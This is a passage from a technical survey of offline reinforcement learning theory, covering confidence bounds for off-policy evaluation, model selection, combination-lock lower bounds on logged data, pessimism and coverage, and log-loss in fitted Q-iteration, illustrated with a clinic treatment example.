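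The original inequality, which they left as an open problem, is false in general. One counterexample has two records with the same context and two possible actions, of which only the first is correct. The logging policy picks each action half the time, and the target policy picks the first with probability 0.1, so the weights are 0.2 and 1.8. The self-normalized estimate is 1 if both logged actions are correct, 0.1 if one is and 0 if neither is, so its average is 0.30. The inequality would require that average to be at most 0.19. Under the one-correct-action assumption, the inequality holds if, in every context, the target policy is at least as likely as the logging policy to choose correctly. The failures therefore involve policies that are worse than the logging policy in some contexts, and the discrepancy shrinks as the number of records grows.

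### Tighter bounds since 2021

Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, replace each weighted reward WR with log(1 + λWR)/λ, which is close to WR when WR is small but grows much more slowly when WR is large. For a λ fixed in advance, the average of these terms minus ln(1/δ)/(λn) lies below the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. This bound allows any rewards between 0 and 1 and requires no simulation. For the clinic, with λ = 1/√n, the bound is 54% instead of 19%, and it exceeds the doctors' 63.5% at about 6,500 records instead of 60,000.

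On the kropt dataset, the logarithmic smoothing bound was tighter than that of Kuzborskij and colleagues at all seven sample sizes. With 16,384 records, it was 3.5% away from the true value, while theirs was 25.7% away. The rewards in that test were noisy, which violates the one-correct-action assumption. But logarithmic smoothing was also tighter overall across 11 datasets and about 500 settings, some without noise.

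Sakhi and colleagues also tested policy selection with the logging policy as one of four candidates. In 110 runs, choosing by a confidence bound never picked a policy worse than the logging policy, while choosing by a plain estimate sometimes did. Logarithmic smoothing found the best policy about as often as the self-normalized estimate. All these bounds depend on coverage. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) gives bounds that allow for missing actions, but with a bias term for the lack of overlap between the policies.

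### Intervals for decisions over many steps

For MDPs, two other papers that Szepesvári co-wrote avoid multiplying importance weights across steps, and neither requires the logging probabilities.

*CoinDICE* (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) estimates a ratio for each state and action, which is how often the target policy would visit it, with later visits discounted, divided by how often it appears in the data. Averaging the logged rewards with these ratios as weights gives the policy's value. The ratios must satisfy a balance condition: the visits to each state and action must equal those that start there plus the discounted visits that arrive through transitions. CoinDICE enforces this condition only for a chosen set of features, which causes no error if the true value function is a weighted sum of them.

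A confidence interval can be computed by varying how much each record counts. The interval runs from the lowest to the highest value produced by any reweighting of the data within a set distance of equal weights. For a 95% interval, that distance is 3.84/n, where n is the number of records and 3.84 comes from the chi-squared distribution. Finding the endpoints takes only two optimisations.

The coverage of this interval approaches 95% as the number of records grows, if the records are independent and the optimisation has a unique solution. Dai and colleagues also prove a finite-sample guarantee for a wider interval, but they found that this interval could be conservative and used the asymptotic one in their experiments. They ran 200 trials in each setting. One setting was FrozenLake, a small grid world where the logging policy's value was 0.24 and the optimal policy's was 0.74. CoinDICE gave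 narrower intervals than methods based on importance weighting, and its actual coverage was closer to the stated level. On Reacher, a simulated robot arm, they used neural networks, and coverage fell below the stated level. They measured coverage there against the median estimate of many networks trained on the logged data, so the test didn't count errors that those networks share.

Hao, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference*, resample the data to estimate the uncertainty of fitted Q-evaluation. From K logged episodes, they draw K with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all, and rerun fitted Q-evaluation on the new set. After many repetitions, the spread of the new estimates around the original one approximates the spread of the original estimate around the policy's true value.

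The method resamples whole episodes because the steps within an episode depend on one another. In Cliff Walking, a small grid world, resampling by episode closely reproduced the true distribution of errors, while resampling single steps gave an irregular and incorrect one.

The method also estimates the correlation between the errors in two policies' estimates, which matters for choosing between them. Suppose each estimate has a standard error of 5 points. The difference between the estimates has a standard error of about 7 points if the errors are independent, but about 2.2 points if their correlation is 0.9. In the second case, a gap of 5 points is fairly strong evidence that one policy is better, even though the policies' individual confidence intervals overlap.

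These guarantees are also asymptotic. Hao and colleagues prove that, with linear features, the error approaches a normal distribution as the data grow, with the smallest variance any unbiased estimator can have, and that the bootstrap recovers this distribution. They assume Bellman completeness and data that cover every feature direction. They describe finite-sample intervals as typically "overly-conservative", and the clinic example is consistent with this. But an asymptotic guarantee doesn't specify how many records are enough. As far as Kuzborskij and colleagues could tell, this is why the empirical-likelihood bounds in the earlier experiments missed their stated error level.

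### Choosing the evaluation method itself

Evaluation methods for MDPs have settings, such as the features, the size of a neural network or the learning rate, and different settings can produce different value functions from the same data. Held-out records can't show directly which one is right, because no record contains the true value of a state. A natural check is the temporal-difference error, the gap between a state's estimated value and the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. Its average square is misleading when transitions are random. Suppose a first state leads with equal chance to a state with a reward of 1 or a state with a reward of 0, with no discounting. The true values are 0.5, 1 and 0, and their squared errors over the two steps add up to 0.25 on average, while the wrong values 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25 give only 0.125.

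Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, avoid squaring. They multiply each candidate's temporal-difference errors by the values of every candidate in turn, average each product over the data and take the largest average in absolute size. For the true value function all these averages tend to zero, because the random parts cancel out. They call the method LSTD-Tournament and choose the candidate with the smallest result. If the true function is among the m candidates, the error in the policy's value is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

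(24 × V_max³/σ) × √(log(8m/δ)/n),

where σ is the smallest singular value of the LSTD matrix for any pair containing the true function and one other candidate. With rewards up to 1 and γ = 0.9, the numerator alone is 24,000, so the formula shows how fast the error shrinks but is hardly usable as a margin of error.

Liu and colleagues tested LSTD-Tournament on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with 3,200 logged steps. The candidates came from 15 versions of the simulator that differed in gravity or in the amount of noise. Some other methods did better in particular versions but failed badly in others, while LSTD-Tournament was reliable throughout. All the methods did worse when the true simulator was not among the candidates.

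Candidates whose settings differ only slightly are often nearly identical, which can make σ almost zero. In *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026) instead multiply the temporal-difference errors by the differences between candidates. The ideal multiplier would be the candidate's own error, and the difference between it and another candidate is close to that error whenever the other is nearly right. They also subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the difference. Their guarantee compares the chosen function with the best one available, so no candidate has to be exactly right, and near-duplicates do no harm. The method was often more accurate than LSTD-Tournament on Hopper and about as accurate on the DeepOPE benchmark.

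The basic version still needs a condition on how the Bellman recursion behaves under the logged data. Van der Laan and colleagues can remove this condition by reweighting the data with the same kind of visit ratios that CoinDICE uses, but this requires estimating the ratios and choosing settings for that estimate as well. They provide another tournament for choosing among ratio estimates, which doesn't need the extra condition but still requires the data to cover every state and action that the target policy reaches.

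## How much logged data is needed to learn a good policy

Evaluating a policy requires data that cover it. A learner searching for the best policy doesn't know beforehand which states that policy will reach, so its data may have to cover far more. Most earlier results assumed coverage, and their guarantees depended on how often the logging policy visits its rarest states and actions. Nobody knows those frequencies in advance, so such guarantees are of little help in planning data collection. In *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Xiao, Lee, Szepesvári and colleagues instead ask how much data a learner needs if the designer picks the best possible logging policy but has to fix it before learning anything about the MDP. A hospital would be in this position if its ethics board had to approve the whole procedure before the first patient was treated.

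They compare this with sampling freely over states and actions. In free sampling, the designer can request a record of any action in any state, which in practice usually takes a simulator. With a logging policy, each episode begins at the starting state, and a later state appears in the data only if the policy's own actions lead there. For problems with a fixed horizon, they prove that every learning method then needs at least on the order of

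A^min(S−1, H) / ε²

episodes in the worst case. A is the number of actions, S is the number of states, H is the number of steps in an episode, and ε is the largest acceptable gap between the value of the learned policy and that of the best one. With free sampling, the number of records grows only in proportion to S × A, multiplied by 1/ε² and a power of the effective horizon.

### The combination lock

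The proof uses an MDP that works like a combination lock. Suppose there are 2 actions, 21 states and 20 steps. Twenty of the states form a chain, and each has one right action, which leads to the next state in the chain. The wrong action leads to the remaining state, where the agent stays until the episode ends. All rewards are zero except the one for the right action at the twentieth step, which has a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of either 2ε or −2ε. If the mean is 2ε, the best policy takes the right action at every step. If it is −2ε, the best policy takes a wrong action at some step and earns 0.

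A logging policy that picks each action half the time gets all twenty actions right about once in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 episodes. The other episodes contain no information about which case is true. A single success isn't enough, because the final reward is noisy. For ε = 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the bound comes to about 21 million episodes, which would contain about 20 observations of the final reward. There are only 42 combinations of state and action, so sampling them evenly would give 20 observations of that reward in about 850 records.

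A learner that could adapt as it went along would also find this lock easy. Each wrong action reveals the right one for that state, so the learner would fail at most 20 times before it had the whole sequence. (Li and colleagues had used a similar lock in 2015 to argue that evaluation can take exponentially many episodes, but they gave no formal proof.)

Every other fixed policy has the same problem, because its worst-case lock is the one where the right action in each state is the action the policy takes least often. If a policy takes one action 90% of the time in every state, it opens that lock once in 10²⁰ episodes.

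The exponent is the smaller of S − 1 and H because a lock cannot be longer than an episode and needs a new state for each step. If either number is small, learning from logged data is feasible. The difficulty remains when the value function is represented by features. For discounted rewards, Xiao and colleagues prove the same kind of bound with the number of features in place of S. Their bound holds even if the features represent every policy's value exactly.

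Starting from a good logging policy need not reduce the amount of data required, because a policy can be nearly optimal in value while its data rarely show what the optimal policy would do. With ε = 0.1, opening the lock is worth at most 0.2, so a policy that almost never opens it is already within about 0.2 of the best. To halve this gap, a learner still has to find out whether the final reward is positive, so the same bound applies.

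If the goal is the long-run average reward, no fixed amount of data is enough for every problem. Xiao and colleagues change the end of the lock so that the last state leads, with a small probability p, to a state that gives a positive (or negative) reward forever, and otherwise leads back to the start. A policy that keeps opening the lock eventually reaches the permanent state, so its long-run average is the same however small p is. But the number of records needed grows as 1/p, so for any fixed amount of data, there is a p so small that the records will probably not include the permanent state. A finite horizon or discounting prevents this, because rewards that arrive too late count for little or nothing.

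### The corrected upper bound

Xiao and colleagues also give an upper bound for the *plug-in* method, which estimates the transition probabilities from the data and then computes the best policy as if the estimates were exact. In the first version of their paper, they claimed that the uniform policy, which picks each action with equal probability at every step, was nearly the best way to collect data for this method. In the proof, they treated this policy as equivalent to picking one deterministic policy at random and following it for the whole episode.

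Following the uniform policy produces different data from drawing a deterministic policy at random for each episode. Suppose that in some state one action keeps the agent there and the other makes it leave permanently. The uniform policy chooses to stay 20 times in a row about once in a million episodes, while a randomly drawn deterministic policy always stays in half of the episodes. The revised text, *The Curse of Working with Policy-induced Data in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, proves the upper bound only for the random mixture of deterministic policies. Whether the uniform policy has a similar guarantee is an open question.

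For discounted rewards, the corrected bound is, up to logarithmic factors,

S³ × A^(min(H, S)+2) / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²)

episodes, and Xiao and colleagues state that the same proof works for a fixed horizon. For a lock with 2 actions, 21 states and 20 steps, S³ and the two extra powers of A make this about 37,000 times the lower bound, before counting the horizon factor and constants. The two bounds nevertheless have almost the same exponent.

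The lower and upper bounds match less closely for discounted rewards when there are many states. With discounting, H is an effective horizon, the number of steps after which rewards are too heavily discounted to matter, and the two proofs use different cut-offs. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the exponent of A is 16 in the lower bound and 51 in the upper bound. When there are few states, S determines both exponents, and they differ by only 3.

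### Near-expert data and pessimism

These results seem hard to reconcile with the many published successes of offline reinforcement learning. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks partly explain the discrepancy. They examined the datasets and concluded that the promising results "are almost always produced" on data from a noisy version of a near-optimal policy. They call this data collection unrealistic and argue that it favours algorithms that exploit it, such as pessimistic ones. They also cite Qin and colleagues (2021), who complain that benchmarks often omit an obvious comparison with the near-optimal policy without the noise. If the learned policy does no better than that policy, the learner may only have removed the noise.

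Xiao and colleagues don't report how many datasets they checked. Near-expert data is also sometimes realistic, since hospital records mostly come from trained doctors. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) analyse near-expert data in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*. Their measure of coverage is like concentrability, but takes the largest ratio for the optimal policy only. A ratio of 1 means that the data comes from an expert. For the lock, the ratio is about a million under uniform logging, because the optimal policy always reaches the final reward and the data almost never does.

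Pessimism helps when the ratio is near 1. For example, suppose a clinic has 999 records of treatment A, which works for 70% of patients, and one record of treatment B, which works for 40%. There is a 40% chance that the one patient given B recovered, in which case a learner that picks the treatment with the highest average will switch everyone to B. The switch would mean 30 fewer recoveries per hundred patients, so the average loss, given the 40% chance of switching, is 12 per hundred. A pessimistic learner keeps A because it gives B a low score after one record, whether or not the patient recovered. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for nearly expert data, the pessimistic learner's shortfall shrinks like 1/n instead of the usual 1/√n, where n is the number of records.

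But suppose B really works for 90% of patients. The pessimistic learner still keeps A and loses 20 recoveries per hundred, while the learner that picks the highest average loses only 2. In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021), Xiao, Wu and colleagues, including Szepesvári, study this trade-off for one-step problems without contexts. They consider rules that add a multiple of the uncertainty to each action's average (optimism), subtract it (pessimism) or ignore it. All these rules are minimax optimal, up to minor factors. The action with the fewest records determines the worst case, and no rule can make up for the missing data.

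They also prove that no method can be close to the best possible on every individual problem, so they propose another criterion for choosing between the rules. It is more lenient on problems where the value of the best action is hard to predict from the data. Pessimism is optimal by this criterion, which supports using it when the logging policy was probably good, as doctors' habits often are, but the argument is much weaker for data from an arbitrary policy. For many-step problems, Xiao, Lee and their co-authors prove an upper bound for a pessimistic method as well, but they don't expect the method to do much better than plug-in in the worst case.

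### When coverage is enough

The lock is hard because the data almost never reach the important state. When there are few states, learning is possible if the data cover every state and action that any policy can reach. When there are too many states to treat separately, success also depends on the learner's class of value functions. Chen and Jiang conjectured in 2019 that good coverage and realizability would not be enough in that case.

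Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, construct problems with two actions, a concentrability of at most 16, and a class of only two functions that contains the value function of every policy. They prove that any algorithm still needs on the order of S^(1/3) records, where S is the number of states, to avoid losing a constant fraction of the achievable value. For a trillion states, that is about 10,000 records multiplied by an unspecified constant, and the requirement grows without limit as states are added.

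The difficulty comes from what Foster and colleagues call over-coverage, meaning that their data include states no policy can reach. These states don't affect which policy is best, but the learner can't tell them apart from the reachable ones, and the resulting correlations hide the true transition dynamics. This can't happen in the same form when the data come from running policies. Foster and colleagues prove a second bound for such data, which is polynomial in the number of states unless the concentrability or the effective horizon is small enough to make an exponential term smaller than the polynomial one.

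Both results assume that each record is a separate transition: a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári (2024), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL*, show that the answer changes if the data consist of full trajectories from a single logging policy. They assume that the value function of every memoryless policy is a weighted sum of d known features, and that concentrability is at most C. Up to logarithmic factors, on the order of

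C⁴ × H⁷ × d⁴ / ε²

trajectories are then enough, however many states there are. This is a result about growth rates. With C, H and d all equal to 10 and ε = 1, the formula gives 10¹⁵ trajectories.

Their method depends on skipping states where the choice of action hardly matters. The *range* of a state is the most that the choice of action there can change the value under any policy. If the range is tiny, the learner can follow the logging policy and lose almost nothing. Weisz and colleagues had shown in 2023 that skipping the low-range states makes the process approximately a *linear MDP*. In a linear MDP, the expected reward plus the expected value of any function at the next state is a weighted sum of the features. Linear regression can then work backwards from the last step without separately assuming Bellman completeness.

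Suppose a course of treatment has ten visits and the choice of dose makes almost no difference at visits 4 to 6. To evaluate a dose given at visit 3, the method adds the rewards from visits 3 to 6 to the estimated value at visit 7. A full trajectory contains all of these numbers, but a separate transition from visit 3 ends at visit 4, and with a huge number of states there will probably be no other record that continues from the same state.

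The learner isn't given the states to skip, so it considers every rule of a certain form. For each rule, it computes the set of value functions consistent with the data, and it rejects the rule if these functions disagree too much on the logged states and actions. Among the remaining rules, it optimistically picks the one with the highest estimated value at the start. The correct rule passes the test with high probability, so this estimate is not far below the optimum. The estimate is also reliable because concentrability ensures that the data cover every policy, so functions that agree on the data also agree, on average, on the states and actions the chosen policy reaches.

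The lock is consistent with this theorem. It satisfies the linearity assumption, with one feature for each of the 42 combinations of state and action, but its concentrability under uniform logging is at least 2²⁰. The fourth power of 2²⁰ is about 10²⁴, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for the lock.

Tkachuk and colleagues know of no efficient way to search over skipping rules, and they leave open whether any algorithm can learn in this setting with a reasonable amount of computation. They also don't know whether their formula is the best possible. The assumption that every policy's value function is linear seems important, since Jia and colleagues (2024) showed that evaluation can need exponentially many trajectories when only the target policy's value function is linear.

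Covering every policy is a demanding requirement, and pessimism is supposed to work with data that cover only a good one. The guarantee of Rashidinejad and colleagues holds for such data, but the amount it requires grows with the number of states. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) show in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* that this dependence can remain even when the data cover the optimal policy well and the learner uses a class of only four value functions that satisfies both realizability and Bellman completeness.

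The learner first chooses between two actions. Both lead to situations that are equally valuable under perfect play, but the logged data show the best final action after only one of them, so the learner would have to guess after the other. To find out which first action is safe, it must either find the same intermediate state in two records or detect a small difference Δ in the first reward. This takes on the order of √S or 1/Δ² records, whichever is smaller. Logging full trajectories doesn't solve the problem, although the bound is then also capped at a quantity exponential in the horizon. The learner can therefore have a nearly exact estimate of the optimal value function and still be unable to tell which policy is safe. Liu, Snyder and Wei also identify conditions that make learning possible, such as a large enough gap between the best and second-best actions in every state.

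### Log-loss in fitted Q-iteration

Even with good coverage, the amount of data depends on how the learner fits its value function. *Fitted Q-iteration*, which adapts fitted value iteration to logged data, usually fits its functions by minimising squared error. Ayoub, Wang and colleagues (2024), again with Szepesvári, replace the squared error with log-loss in *Switching the Loss Reduces the Cost in Batch Reinforcement Learning*. They work with costs instead of rewards. For costs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a prediction f and a target y, the log-loss is

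−y ln f − (1 − y) ln(1 − f).

Log-loss penalizes a prediction error more heavily when the true mean is near 0 or 1. Predicting 6% when the true mean is 1% adds over six times as much expected log-loss as predicting 55% when it is 50%, while both mistakes add the same expected squared error. The heavier penalty makes statistical sense because a quantity between 0 and 1 can't vary much if its mean is close to either end, so small deviations there are more informative.

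Ayoub and colleagues prove that the amount of data needed with log-loss depends on the optimal policy's cost, v*. With n samples, the learned policy's shortfall from the optimal policy shrinks like √(v*/n) + 1/n, leaving out factors for coverage, horizon and the size of the function class. When the optimal policy reliably reaches its goal at no cost, only the 1/n term remains, so ten times the accuracy takes ten times as much data instead of a hundred times. In their experiments on problems of this kind, log-loss needed fewer samples than squared loss. The proof still assumes concentrability and Bellman completeness, so log-loss doesn't help when the goal is never reached in the data.

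*Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a more general explanation. It shows that a small mean absolute error in the value function limits the policy's shortfall more tightly than a small mean squared error does, and that log-loss is better suited to reducing the absolute error. Its supporting experiments used only an inverted pendulum, a standard balancing task, so it is unclear how much the choice of loss matters on other tasks.

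### From pessimism to optimism

A clinic that adopts a policy keeps collecting data. Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvári (2025) study this situation for one-step problems without contexts in *Balancing Optimism and Pessimism in Offline-to-Online Learning*. The learner starts with logged data it didn't choose, then acts and observes the results for an unknown number of rounds.

In the clinic example, there are 999 records of A, which works for 70% of patients, and one record of B. If B works for 40%, trying it on 20 patients means about 6 fewer recoveries than giving them A. If B works for 90%, never trying it means about 2,000 fewer recoveries over the next 10,000 patients. With only 10 patients left to treat, a B that works for 90% could add just 2 recoveries, and the clinic would have little time to learn from the trial. Pessimism is therefore sensible for a short deployment, and optimism, which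 tries poorly known actions because they might be good, is better for a long one.

The difficulty is that the length of use may be unknown in advance. Sentenac and colleagues' algorithm keeps a budget for exploration. It takes the action with the highest upper confidence bound when the budget covers the possible loss, and otherwise the action with the highest lower bound. They prove that at any point its total reward is nearly as high as that of the better of the two strategies. They expect the idea to extend beyond these simple problems, but the proof doesn't cover MDPs, where exploration can lead to states that are hard to recover from.
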